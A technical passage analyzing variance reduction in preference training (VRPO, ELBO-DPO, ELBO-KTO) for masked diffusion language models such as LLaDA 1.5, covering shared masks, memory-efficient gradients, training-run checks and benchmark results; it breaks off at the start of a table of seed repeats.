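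Complementary masks need an adjustment to work with the fixed-count estimator used in LLaDA 1.5. If the first copy masks all $L$ tokens, its complement masks none, so the weight $L/l$ is undefined. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* adapts complementary masks to this estimator and combines them with shared masks, again for reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues mention that coupled sampling could complement VRPO but did not try it.

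*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) reduces the variance by fixing some tokens so that they are never masked. The estimate is less noisy because there are fewer tokens to predict, but it now measures how likely the remaining tokens are given the fixed ones. In DPO, this would change the preference score, which would no longer credit or penalize the policy for the fixed part of each response.

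## Using the same masks for the policy and the reference

The preference score depends on the difference between the policy's ELBO and the reference's for each response. If both models score the same masked copies, much of the noise in the two estimates is the same and cancels in the subtraction. Sharing masked copies is the third part of VRPO, after the larger budget and the rule of one masked copy per timestep, and it requires no extra network passes.

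### The variance of a difference

For one response, let $V_\theta$ and $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the variances of the policy's and the reference's ELBO estimates over random maskings. Write each estimate as its mean plus an error, $e_\theta$ or $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The error of the difference is $e_\theta - e_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and averaging its square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat B_{\pi_\theta} - \hat B_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big] = V_\theta + V_{\mathrm{ref}} - 2\rho\sqrt{V_\theta V_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

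where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. With separate masks the errors are independent, so $\rho = 0$ and the variances add up. With shared masks, any positive correlation lowers the total. If both variances equal $V$, the result is $2V(1-\rho)$ instead of $2V$, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 90% of the variance. Each estimate keeps its own mean, so the score remains unbiased.

LLaDA 1.5 draws masks independently for the chosen and the rejected response. The score variance is therefore $\beta^2$ times the sum of two such expressions, one for each response, and sharing masks between the policy and the reference lowers both.

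In the two-token example, suppose the original predictions come from the policy. Suppose also that the reference assigns probability 0.45 to $a$ and 0.4 to $b$ when both are masked, 0.75 to $a$ when $b$ is visible, and 0.5 to $b$ when $a$ is visible.

| Masked tokens | Probability of the draw | Policy estimate | Reference estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/2 | −1.609 | −1.715 | 0.105 |
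| only $a$ | 1/4 | −0.446 | −0.575 | 0.129 |
| only $b$ | 1/4 | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |

The true difference is 0.085. With shared masks, every draw gives an estimate between 0 and 0.129, and the variance is 0.0025. The correlation between the policy and reference estimates is 0.995. With separate masks, the policy's draw might mask only $a$ while the reference's draw masks both tokens, which gives a difference of 1.27. The variance with separate masks is 0.447, about 180 times higher.

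For a single shared copy with $l$ masked tokens, the difference is

$$\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i \in M} \log \frac{p_\theta(y^i \mid x, \tilde y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^i \mid x, \tilde y)}.$$

When a draw masks a rare name that is hard for both models to predict, the name adds a large negative number to each ELBO estimate. Because the models share masks, these numbers nearly cancel in the difference between the estimates. The remaining variation comes from differences in how much training has changed the predictions.

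### Why an exact reference ELBO would be worse

The reference never changes, so a developer could estimate its ELBO once from thousands of masked copies and store the result. This removes $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but the policy's noise no longer cancels. In the example, the variance would be 0.231 with an exact reference ELBO and 0.0025 with a noisy one estimated from the same masks as the policy's.

Storing reference estimates still makes sense if the masks are stored with them. Jindal and colleagues computed their reference estimates before training to avoid loading both models at once, and they also shared random draws between the models. Doing both requires later evaluating the policy on the same masked copies that produced the stored values.

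Simulation textbooks call this synchronization. Kleijnen, Ridder and Rubinstein (2010), in *Variance Reduction Techniques in Monte Carlo Methods*, describe it as ensuring that the same random numbers generate the same variables in both systems. Starting both models from the same seed may not be enough, because if one model's pass uses an extra random number, say for dropout, all later masks differ. It is safer to create the masked copies once and give them to both models.

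### Antithetic sampling or common random numbers

Zhu and colleagues call the technique antithetic sampling, but in the simulation literature that name usually refers to something close to the opposite. Casarin, Craiu and colleagues trace antithetic coupling to Hammersley and Morton, who in 1956 reduced variance by generating pairs of negatively correlated random variables.

Antithetic variates are for estimating one quantity from an average of two results $X_1$ and $X_2$. The variance of that average is

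$$\tfrac14\big(\mathrm{Var}[X_1] + \mathrm{Var}[X_2] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[X_1, X_2]\big),$$

so a negative covariance helps. The usual way to get one is to use a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for the first result and $1-U$ for the second. For a difference between two systems, the covariance has a minus sign and should be positive, so one uses the same $U$ in both. Kleijnen and colleagues call this method common random numbers and describe its requirement as "precisely the opposite" of the one for antithetic variates. Haas (2020), in *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques*, draws the same line: common random numbers are for comparing alternative systems and antithetic variates for analyzing a single one.

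By this standard, shared masks are common random numbers. Jindal and colleagues use that name when they introduce VRPO, though they return to "antithetic sampling" in their theory section. "Antithetic sampling" is defensible if one treats the difference as a sum of $\hat B_{\pi_\theta}$ and $-\hat B_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which are negatively correlated under shared masks. But the name could mislead someone implementing the method into masking one token for the reference whenever both are masked for the policy, and both whenever one is masked for the policy. In the two-token example, this raises the variance of the difference to 0.70, compared with 0.447 for independent masks.

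MIRROR, the fine-tuning method of Jia and colleagues, is antithetic in the classical sense, because it makes two masked copies for the same model from $U_i$ and $1-U_i$. A DPO program could use such pairs and also share each copy between policy and reference, but Haas warns that combining the two techniques can backfire. To see why, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the policy's results on two antithetic copies and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ the reference's. The covariance between the two differences is

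$$\mathrm{Cov}[X_1, X_2] + \mathrm{Cov}[Y_1, Y_2] - \mathrm{Cov}[X_1, Y_2] - \mathrm{Cov}[Y_1, X_2].$$

If the pairing makes all four covariances negative, the first two terms lower the variance and the last two raise it. When the policy and the reference are nearly identical, the four terms almost cancel, and the sign of the remainder is hard to predict.

### The measured effect

Zhu and colleagues used four masked copies per ELBO estimate, each at its own timestep. They measured a score variance of 2,183.7 when the policy and the reference did not share masks, and 2.2 when they did. Reducing the variance as much by only adding copies would take about 4,000 copies per ELBO estimate.

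These figures also show how noisy the ELBO estimates are. With $\beta = 0.2$, a score variance of 2,183.7 means the four ELBO estimates have an average variance of about 13,600, or a standard deviation of 117. With shared masks, the difference between the policy and reference estimates for one response has a standard deviation of about 5.

The gradient variance fell much less, from 10.6 to 2.5, because sharing masks reduces the variance of the weight $\sigma(-\hat s)$ but not that of the gradient of the policy's ELBO. Kleijnen and colleagues similarly recommend common random numbers for comparing systems but not for predicting the output of one system.

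A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Let $w$ be the weight and $V_\nabla$ the variance of the score gradient, as before. If the weight were independent of the ELBO gradients, the variance of the update for one pair would be

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,V_\nabla + \mathrm{Var}[w]\,\|\nabla s\|^2.$$

Without shared masks, the weight is roughly equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, so the variance is $V_\nabla/2 + \|\nabla s\|^2/4$. A steady weight of 0.5 reduces this at least twofold, to $V_\nabla/4$. For a pair that the policy has partly learned, a steady weight of 0.35 reduces it at least fourfold, to $0.12\,V_\nabla$. The measured ratio is 4.2. Once the weight is steady, only more or better-chosen masked copies for the policy can reduce the remaining variance.

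Benchmark scores changed far less than the variances, and a few were higher without sharing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more diverse data patterns. This explanation is doubtful, because the reference's masked copies do not contribute to the ELBO gradients. With or without sharing, the policy learns to predict tokens from the same number of its own masked copies.

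### From identical models to different ones

At the first training step, the two models are identical, so with shared masks the estimated score is exactly zero for any budget. After a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the two models' ELBO estimates on one masked copy differ by approximately $\Delta \cdot \nabla_\theta z$, where $z$ is the policy's estimate. For a fixed direction of change, the variance of this difference over masks therefore grows with the square of the distance from the reference. A variance measured under shared masks applies only to the checkpoint at which it was measured.

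The proof that sharing masks helps assumes that the correlation stays positive. A standard result guarantees this when both outputs rise or fall together with each random number, but nobody has shown that a network's log-probabilities depend on its masks this way. For the conference version, Zhu and colleagues therefore measured the correlation on 128 examples, giving the policy and the reference the same masks and estimating each ELBO from four masked copies.

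| Checkpoint | Correlation | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.999985 | 0.000015 |
| Step 40 | 0.999962 | 0.000038 |
| Step 60 | 0.999927 | 0.000073 |
| Step 80 | 0.999890 | 0.000110 |
| Step 100 | 0.999848 | 0.000152 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 0.999152 | 0.000848 |

The correlation keeps falling, fastest early on, but remains very high. Its distance from 1 grows tenfold between steps 20 and 100, then less than sixfold over the remaining roughly 5,400 steps.

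However, these correlations appear to be computed across the 128 examples, while the proposition is about repeated maskings of one response. Differences in length between responses would produce a high correlation across examples even with separate masks. Suppose the two models have identical true ELBOs, with a standard deviation of 300 across responses, and the masking noise has a standard deviation of 117. Separate masks would then give a correlation of 0.87 across examples, although the correlation across repeated maskings of any one response would be zero.

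The table still gives an upper bound on the noise that remains in the difference, because that noise cannot exceed the total variation that the correlation leaves unexplained. With the same invented spread of 300, and equal variances for the two models, a correlation of 0.999152 across examples implies an average correlation of at least 0.993 within responses.

The score variances give more direct evidence, since they come from eight repeated maskings of each pair. If the two models' variances are equal, the ratio of the score variance with sharing to the score variance without it is $1 - \rho$. The measured ratio is 2.2/2,183.7, or about 0.001, so the correlation within a response is about 0.999. If the two models' variances are unequal, the correlation must be slightly higher. Zhu and colleagues measured the score variances at one unspecified checkpoint, so the table is the only evidence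 about how the correlation changes during training.

LLaDA 1.5 stayed close to its reference, and sharing masks would help less after a larger change. In the earlier example of a rejected response whose ELBO fell while its likelihood rose, training cut the probability of $b$ with $a$ visible from 0.5 to 0.1. If the predictions before training serve as the reference and those after it as the policy, the difference between the ELBOs has a variance of 3.01 with separate masks and 2.39 with shared ones. The correlation has dropped to 0.38, and sharing removes only a fifth of the variance.

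Control variates, another standard technique, can recover a little of the lost variance reduction. The technique subtracts the reference's sampling error multiplied by an adjustable coefficient, whereas shared masks fix that coefficient at 1. It requires a precise value for the reference's ELBO, which a developer could compute in advance. In this example, even the best coefficient lowers the variance only from 2.39 to 2.37, because most of the noise now comes from the policy alone.

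### Sharing between chosen and rejected responses

The chosen and rejected responses rarely line up well enough to share masks, even though the score also subtracts the rejected response's ELBO difference from the chosen response's. In one preference pair that Zhu and colleagues print, for a multiple-choice question about the water cycle, the chosen response is the correct option followed by a short explanation, and the rejected one is the single letter "B". A mask pattern for the explanation has no counterpart in the one-letter answer.

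The two responses could still use the same timestep, or the same share of masked tokens, but this may increase the variance. Let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the policy-minus-reference differences for the chosen and the rejected response on one masked copy of each. Sharing a timestep reduces the variance of $d_w - d_l$ only if $d_w$ and $d_l$ tend to rise and fall together, and DPO pushes them in opposite directions. Suppose that heavy masking gives $d_w = 2$ and $d_l = -2$, light masking gives 1 and −1, and the two levels are equally likely. With independent timesteps, the variance of $d_w - d_l$ is 0.5. With a common timestep, the difference is either 4 or 2, and its variance is 1.

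If training lowers both ELBOs, a common timestep could help instead. Zhu and colleagues used one only when measuring variances at fixed timesteps. Those measurements exclude the noise from drawing timesteps, so they don't settle the question. Sharing masks between two responses is more promising when both begin with the same sentences. Using the same masks in that opening and the same number of masked tokens overall could cancel some of the gradient noise there, which sharing masks with the reference cannot do.

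### Sharing across a batch

Jindal and colleagues propose using the same random numbers for all the examples in a batch, but did not try it for lack of time. The idea suits their method because they subtract the batch average from each score. If noise moves all the scores in a batch up or down together, the subtraction removes it. In their analysis, the variance of a centered score in a batch of $m$ examples is

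$$\frac{m-1}{m}(v - c),$$

where $v$ is the variance of one score and $c$ is the covariance between two scores in the batch.

Their bound on the gradient variance includes a term for the covariance between the gradient errors of different examples, which is zero when each example has its own random numbers. Sharing random numbers across the batch could therefore steady the weights but make the average gradient noisier.

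DPO doesn't subtract a batch average, so it would get only the disadvantage. The variance of an average over $m$ pairs is $v/m + c\,(m-1)/m$, where $v$ is now the variance of the noise in one pair's update and $c$ is the covariance between the noise in two pairs' updates. In a batch of 64, a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors of different pairs would make the variance of the average about seven times as large as with independent errors. Giving different pairs different timesteps is better for DPO, as Jia and colleagues did by spreading timesteps evenly over a batch.

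## Setting up and monitoring a training run

A VRPO training step needs a batch of preference pairs, a trainable policy, a frozen reference and a sampling budget $n$.

1. For each response of $L$ tokens, draw $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $L$. For each number, make one copy of the response with that many tokens masked. Leave the prompt intact, and draw separately for the chosen and the rejected response.
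2. Run the reference on every masked copy without tracking gradients. Average the $n$ results for each response to get its ELBO estimate.
3. Run the policy on the same masked copies and average in the same way.
4. For each pair, combine the four estimates into the score $\hat s$ and compute the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat s)$.
5. Average the loss over the batch, add any supervised loss, compute the gradient and update the policy.

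Each preference pair takes $4n$ passes through a network, half of them with gradients. LLaDA 1.5 was trained with a sampling budget of $n = 8$, so each pair took 32 passes, 16 of them with gradients.

### The memory problem

A program normally stores the intermediate results of each forward pass until the backward pass has used them to compute the gradient. The losses of different pairs add up, so the program can finish one pair, free the memory and start the next. It can't do this with the masked copies of a single pair, because the weight $w = \sigma(-\hat s)$ on each copy's gradient depends on the average over all of them. A direct implementation with $n = 8$ therefore keeps the intermediate results of 16 policy passes in memory.

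The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the objective contains an exponential instead of a log-sigmoid. In *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on H800 GPUs. With a direct implementation, they could fit only four masked copies per response for math and planning tasks, and only two for programming tasks, which have longer prompts.

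Short responses may avoid the problem, but longer ones need another solution. If a prompt and response together take 256 tokens, all 16 masked copies of a pair fit into one sequence of 4,096 tokens.

### Computing the score first

The gradient of the estimated loss is a weighted sum over masked copies. Let $z_w^{(j)}$ and $z_l^{(j)}$ be the policy's results on copy $j$ of the chosen and the rejected response. Then

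$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(\hat s)\big] = -\frac{\beta w}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\nabla_\theta z_w^{(j)} - \nabla_\theta z_l^{(j)}\Big].$$

Once the program knows $w$, it can process each copy separately. It therefore runs the policy twice:

1. Run the policy on all the copies without gradients, compute $\hat s$ and store the number $w$.
2. Run the policy on each copy again, this time with gradients. Multiply the result by $-\beta w/n$ for a chosen copy or $+\beta w/n$ for a rejected one, run the backward pass immediately and free the memory.

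For example, a score of 1.4 gives $w = 0.20$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $n = 8$, each copy's multiplier has a magnitude of 0.005. The program must treat $w$ as a constant in the second run, because the formula already accounts for how the loss depends on the score.

Memory use no longer grows with $n$, but the policy needs $2n$ more forward passes per pair. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, a direct implementation uses the equivalent of $8n$ forward passes per pair, including the reference model's passes, and the two-run version uses $10n$, or 25% more.

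The two-run method is exact if both runs use the same parameters and masked copies, and the network has no other randomness, such as dropout. *LeanGRPO* (2026) makes this argument for the reinforcement learning of diffusion models. If the parameters haven't changed, recomputed log-probabilities have the same values and gradients as stored ones in exact arithmetic, though small rounding differences remain on real hardware. The idea has a precedent in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (2024), where the gradient is a sum of gradients from single denoising steps, all multiplied by one number for the whole sequence of steps.

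A program can avoid the extra passes by handling one pair at a time. It adds up the unweighted gradients of all the copies in a separate buffer, then multiplies the total by the weight once the score is known. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the buffer takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or much less if only a small part of the model is trainable.

Lin and colleagues replaced the objective with a lower bound that is a sum of separate terms, one for each masked copy. This let them use 16 copies per response, or 32 for Sudoku, and their method scored 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points higher than the direct version on all six benchmarks. The bound has the same value and gradient as the original objective when the current policy equals the older policy it is compared with. In reinforcement learning, that older policy can be refreshed at every update.

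In DPO, the reference stays frozen, so this equality would hold only at the first step. A linear approximation to the DPO loss around a score of zero would give every pair a weight of 0.5, which amounts to the unweighted version that Rafailov and colleagues warned against. Computing the score first keeps the original weight for each pair.

### The LLaDA 1.5 recipe

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on 350,000 preference pairs they had collected internally. They removed near-duplicates and samples with personal information or offensive content, and used reward models to select high-quality examples. They also replaced some of the chosen responses with outputs from state-of-the-art language models, so the policy partly learns to imitate stronger models.

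| Type of task | Share of the pairs |
|---|---|
| Creative writing | 35% |
| Knowledge questions | 18% |
| Language-processing tasks | 16% |
| Mathematics | 14% |
| Recommendation | 7% |
| Code generation | 5% |
| Reasoning | 3% |
| Safety and other | small remainder |

Training ran for one epoch (a single pass over the data) with 64 pairs per batch, or about 5,470 updates. The AdamW optimizer used a weight decay of 0.01 and momentum settings of 0.9 and 0.95. The learning rate rose to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first 15 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The DPO coefficient $\beta$ was 0.2, and the supervised fine-tuning loss had a weight of 0.05.

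To use the hardware efficiently, they packed several samples into each sequence of 4,096 tokens, the length used in LLaDA's pretraining. An attention mask prevented tokens from attending to other samples. They filled the rest of each sequence with end-of-text tokens and excluded this padding from the loss.

Training took about 405 hours of H100 GPU time, or roughly four seconds per pair. Zhu and colleagues report that this is about eight times the compute of a run with $n = 1$, which would therefore take around 50 hours, and less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining. The second figure is consistent with Nie and colleagues' report that pretraining LLaDA took 130,000 GPU hours, since 405 hours is 0.3% of that. The comparison with pretraining makes the run look small, though, and the eightfold increase matters more to a developer who starts from a finished model.

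Zhu and colleagues did no hyperparameter search because their hardware was limited. Their settings worked for one model and one dataset, but there is no evidence that these settings are the best, even for that model.

### The loss at the first step

The DPO loss on the first batch should be 0.69 if the policy still equals the reference and both are evaluated with the same masks. A developer can check this before training starts.

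If the loss starts in the tens, the policy and reference models are probably receiving different masked copies. With eight copies per estimate, the variance measured for LLaDA 1.5 without shared masks implies a starting loss of about 13. Computing the reference estimates in advance on other masks would raise the starting loss in the same way.

A small deviation suggests a smaller source of randomness. When the score variance is low, noise around a score of zero raises the loss by about an eighth of the variance, so a starting loss of 0.72 implies a variance of about 0.2. Dropout in one of the models or differences in numerical precision could cause this. Loading the wrong checkpoint as the reference can also move the loss above or below 0.69. The supervised loss needs a separate curve because adding it to the DPO loss would hide these deviations.

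This check cannot detect a reversed sign. If the program uses the cross-entropy where the formula needs the ELBO, the loss still starts at 0.69 and then falls as usual, while the policy learns to prefer the rejected responses. To catch the error, a developer has to track the chosen and rejected responses separately.

### A falling ELBO on chosen responses

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. If training lowers the ELBO of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected one by 13, then with $\beta = 0.2$ the score is 2 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the policy has become less likely to write the chosen response.

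If the chosen ELBO is falling while the rejected ELBO is rising, the likely cause is a reversed sign. If both are falling, the learning rate may be too high, or the two responses may share so much text that lowering the rejected ELBO also lowers the chosen one. A small drop can be harmless, but a steady decline means that probability is moving to responses outside the preference data.

Raw ELBO estimates are too noisy for this purpose. Based on the LLaDA 1.5 measurements with four masked copies, masking alone gives the average of 64 raw estimates a standard deviation of about 15, and differences in response length add more. The average policy-minus-reference difference with shared masks has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Evaluating a fixed set of held-out pairs on the same stored masks throughout the run removes most of the remaining fluctuation between checkpoints, because only the policy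 changes.

The supervised loss counteracts the decline, and its strength depends on how the program scales it. At the start of training, the DPO loss multiplies the gradient of the chosen response's ELBO by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. If the supervised loss is summed over the response's tokens, its weight of 0.05 adds half that amount. At a score of 2, the DPO multiplier falls to 0.024, so the supervised loss raises the chosen response's ELBO about twice as strongly as DPO does. But if the program averages the supervised loss over 200 tokens, its multiplier is 0.00025 and it has almost no effect on a single response.

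Another common measure is the share of pairs with a positive score, which also depends on the noise in the estimates. At a true score of 2, about 91% of estimates are positive with the score variance of 2.2 measured under shared masks, but only about 52% are positive with the variance of 2,183.7 measured without them. A share that stays near 50% may therefore reflect noisy estimates rather than a failure to learn.

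### Too many end-of-text tokens

A model that produces too many end-of-text tokens cuts its answers short. LLaDA 8B Instruct already had this fault because it was fine-tuned on padded responses. During evaluation, Zhu and colleagues set the confidence of the end-of-text token to zero so that the sampler would not favor it. This raised LLaDA 8B Instruct's HumanEval score from 47.6 to 49.4 without further training.

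If the problem gets worse during DPO, the loss may include padding. If a 20-token response is padded to 256 tokens with end-of-text tokens, about 92% of the masked tokens would be padding, and the ELBO would mostly measure how well the model predicts end-of-text. When chosen responses tend to be shorter than rejected ones, training would reward the policy for predicting more of these tokens. One end-of-text token per response should remain in the loss, since the model has to learn where to stop.

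Developers should measure answer lengths before and during training, using the same sampler and maximum length. Otherwise they may mistake a fault of the starting model, or the effect of a change in decoding, for an effect of DPO.

### LLaDA2.0 and DIFFA-2

Bie and colleagues made different choices for the much larger LLaDA2.0. They used 1.5 million preference pairs covering general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and other subjects, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and one masked copy per estimate. They started DPO at the final learning rate of supervised fine-tuning to keep the transition stable. That rate was already known to work for the same model, but it was chosen for a different loss.

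During fine-tuning, they also restricted the share of masked tokens to a middle range. The task is trivial when almost no tokens are masked, and when almost all are masked, the model can learn little beyond how common each token is. In DPO, this restriction would remove some of the noisiest draws, but the average of the remaining draws would no longer be the ELBO.

A VRPO run can be small. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built *DIFFA-2*, a model that answers questions about speech, music and other sounds, by connecting an audio encoder to LLaDA 8B Instruct, and used VRPO as the last of four training stages. They drew four masked copies per estimate and used the same copies for the policy and the reference. Training used about 3,000 pairs and four A100 GPUs.

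A language model wrote each rejected response as a fluent answer with a subtle error about the audio, such as the wrong rhythm or the wrong gender for a speaker. Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs in which the correct answer was clearly better. The two answers in a pair can still be very similar, so the ELBO of the chosen response is especially worth monitoring.

One study trained only about 1.1% of the parameters, using small adapters and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. This may explain why it could use a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times that of LLaDA 1.5.

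The VRPO stage raised the overall score from 68.2 to 69.6 on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, and from 59.4 to 60.5 on MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding. A subscore for reasoning about features such as tone and emotion fell from 44.5 to 43.6. The stage as a whole had a modest benefit, but the comparison includes no run with ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show whether reducing the variance helped.

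### Learning from unpaired labels with ELBO-KTO

Users often rate a single answer as good or bad without seeing an alternative. ELBO-KTO, the method of Jindal and colleagues, adapts Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to masked diffusion models so that they can learn from such ratings. For response $i$, let $\hat r_i$ be the policy's ELBO estimate minus the reference's, and let $q_i$ be $+1$ for a good response and $-1$ for a bad one. The loss for a batch of $m$ responses is

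$$\hat L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta q_i[\hat r_i - \hat b]\big)\Big), \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat r_i.$$

The factor $\lambda_i$ weights good and bad responses relative to each other and can compensate for having more of one kind. The loss falls when good responses rise above the batch average of $\hat r_i$ and bad ones drop below it. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_i = 1$, a response whose $\hat r_i$ is 6 above the average has a loss of 0.35 if it is good and 0.65 if it is bad.

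In the original KTO, the baseline is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. Estimating it for a masked diffusion model would mean generating new responses and computing their ELBOs, which Jindal and colleagues considered too much computation. They instead use the batch average $\hat b$, which requires no extra passes. They treat $\hat b$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the other responses in the batch affect a response's gradient only through its weight.

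With shared masks, every $\hat r_i$ is zero at the first step, so the loss starts at 0.5 when all $\lambda_i$ are 1. The check for a starting loss of 0.69 applies only to DPO.

The method takes $2n$ passes per response instead of $4n$ per pair, which halves the memory for one example. It doesn't reduce total compute on a paired dataset, because each pair becomes two examples. Jindal and colleagues split the pairs in UltraFeedback-Binary this way, a public set with 61,100 training pairs, and also trained on kto-mix-14k, a smaller public set with separate labels. All runs in the table started from LLaDA 8B Instruct and lasted one epoch. The update counts follow from the dataset and batch sizes.

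| Run | Training examples | $n$ | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 | 350,000 pairs | 8 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 5,470 |
| DIFFA-2, VRPO stage | 3,000 pairs | 4 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 4 | 750 |
| ELBO-KTO, kto-mix-14k | 13,500 responses | 8 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 8 | 1,690 |
| ELBO-KTO, UltraFeedback | 122,200 responses | 4 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 8 | 15,300 |

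A language model compared each model's answers with those of LLaDA 8B Instruct in both orders, counting ties as half a win. ELBO-KTO's win rate was 65.9% on kto-mix-14k and 62.3% on UltraFeedback-Binary. A second judge gave similar results, 63.8% and 62.2%. LLaDA 1.5 scored 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts, but Jindal and colleagues caution that it was trained on different data. Their own models had the advantage of being trained on the datasets that supplied the test prompts.

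In April 2026, Jindal and colleagues presented further experiments at a workshop. Unless the table says otherwise, the policy and the reference shared masks.

| Timesteps × copies per timestep | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 57.0% |
| 4 × 1 | 62.5% |
| 8 × 1 | 65.9% |
| 8 × 1, separate masks | 61.1% |
| 4 × 2 | 64.6% |
| 1 × 8 | 66.0% |

A larger budget and shared masks both helped, by more than sampling error in the evaluation would easily explain. The 90% confidence interval for the main result was 63.7% to 68.0%. How eight copies were divided among timesteps made no clear difference. A single timestep did as well as eight, although theory predicts that it gives higher variance.

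The result with separate masks is also better than one might expect from the noise analysis. Noise as large as in LLaDA 1.5 would reduce the average slope of the sigmoid from 0.25 to about 0.03. But AdamW rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, so a weaker gradient need not slow training by the same factor.

### Later work in 2026

Few later models have followed LLaDA 1.5 closely. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (October 2026), a survey, discusses only LLaDA 1.5 and ELBO-KTO in its passage on training diffusion language models with human feedback, but it lists many more methods for reinforcement learning.

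In *AR-MAP*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid ELBO-based preference training. Many recent diffusion language models are converted from autoregressive models, so they train the autoregressive parent, whose likelihoods are exact, with ordinary DPO. They then multiply the resulting parameter changes by a common factor and add them to the diffusion model. They try several factors and keep the one for which the diffusion model ranks the most training pairs correctly. They report results on a par with VRPO or better across six benchmarks.

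This approach needs an autoregressive parent with the same architecture. It would work for LLaDA2.0 but not for LLaDA 1.5, whose starting model Nie and colleagues trained from scratch. VRPO's sampling budget affects only training, so it does not reduce inference efficiency, as the paper claims it does. 405 GPU hours is also not a prohibitive overhead for an 8-billion-parameter model, although the paper describes it that way.

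The VRPO baseline loss printed in *AR-MAP* needs a correction before it is reimplemented. It contains $\log(B_{\pi_\theta}/B_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$ but should contain the difference $B_{\pi_\theta} - B_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, because ELBOs are already on a log scale. If training raises the ELBO of a chosen response from −50 to −48, the ratio is 0.96 and its logarithm is negative, so the printed loss would penalize the improvement.

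## Judging the reported benchmark gains

Zhu and colleagues compared LLaDA 1.5 with its starting model, LLaDA 8B Instruct, and with a model trained by naive ELBO-DPO. The naive method uses one masked copy per estimate and separate masks for the policy and the reference.

| Benchmark | What it tests | LLaDA 8B Instruct | Naive ELBO-DPO | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school math problems | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
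| Math | competition math problems | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | writing Python functions from descriptions | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | basic Python programming | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | answering difficult user requests | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
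| AlignBench | answering user requests in Chinese | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench | conversations with follow-up questions | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

A program can score the first six benchmarks by checking the answer, running the code or testing whether the response obeys the instruction. For Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to judge the responses. AlignBench and MT-Bench use a ten-point scale, and the other scores are percentages.

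LLaDA 1.5 has the highest score in every row, but the gains vary widely. In the 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the scores improved consistently and significantly. The conference abstract has the same numbers but omits "significantly".

The LLaDA 1.5 paper also describes its model as highly competitive in mathematics with other models of its size. On Math, this is almost entirely due to the starting model, LLaDA 8B Instruct, which already scored 42.2, ahead of Dream 7B (39.6), another diffusion model, and LLaMA 3 8B (29.5). On GSM8K, preference training moved LLaDA past d1-LLaDA, a version trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 82.1. However, LLaDA 1.5 had four worked examples in its prompt, and d1-LLaDA had none.

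### Preference training and variance reduction

LLaDA 8B Instruct averages 51.1 across the six program-scored benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for naive ELBO-DPO and 54.0 for LLaDA 1.5. Naive ELBO-DPO added about 0.3 points overall but lowered the scores on Math, HumanEval and IFEval. The changes that make up VRPO added another 2.7 points to the average.

Preference training alone accounts for a larger share of the gain on some benchmarks: 2.1 of the 4.7 points on GSM8K, 1.9 of the 4.3 on Arena-Hard, and 0.4 of the 0.5 on AlignBench.

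Zhu and colleagues' ablation experiments, which changed one part of VRPO at a time, help divide the 2.7 points further. The table gives the average over the same six benchmarks when every masked copy has its own timestep.

| Masked copies per estimate | Separate masks | Shared masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| 4 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| 8 | not tested | 54.0 |

Sharing masks, which requires no extra passes, added 0.5 points with one copy and 1.2 with four. Going from one copy to four added 1.0 points with separate masks and 1.7 with shared ones. Most of VRPO's advantage over naive training therefore depends on the larger budget, which takes eight times the compute.

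### Differences between training runs

For the conference version, Zhu and colleagues repeated the VRPO training with two more random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the three runs, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean.

| Benchmark | LLaDA 8B Instruct | VRPO, three runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
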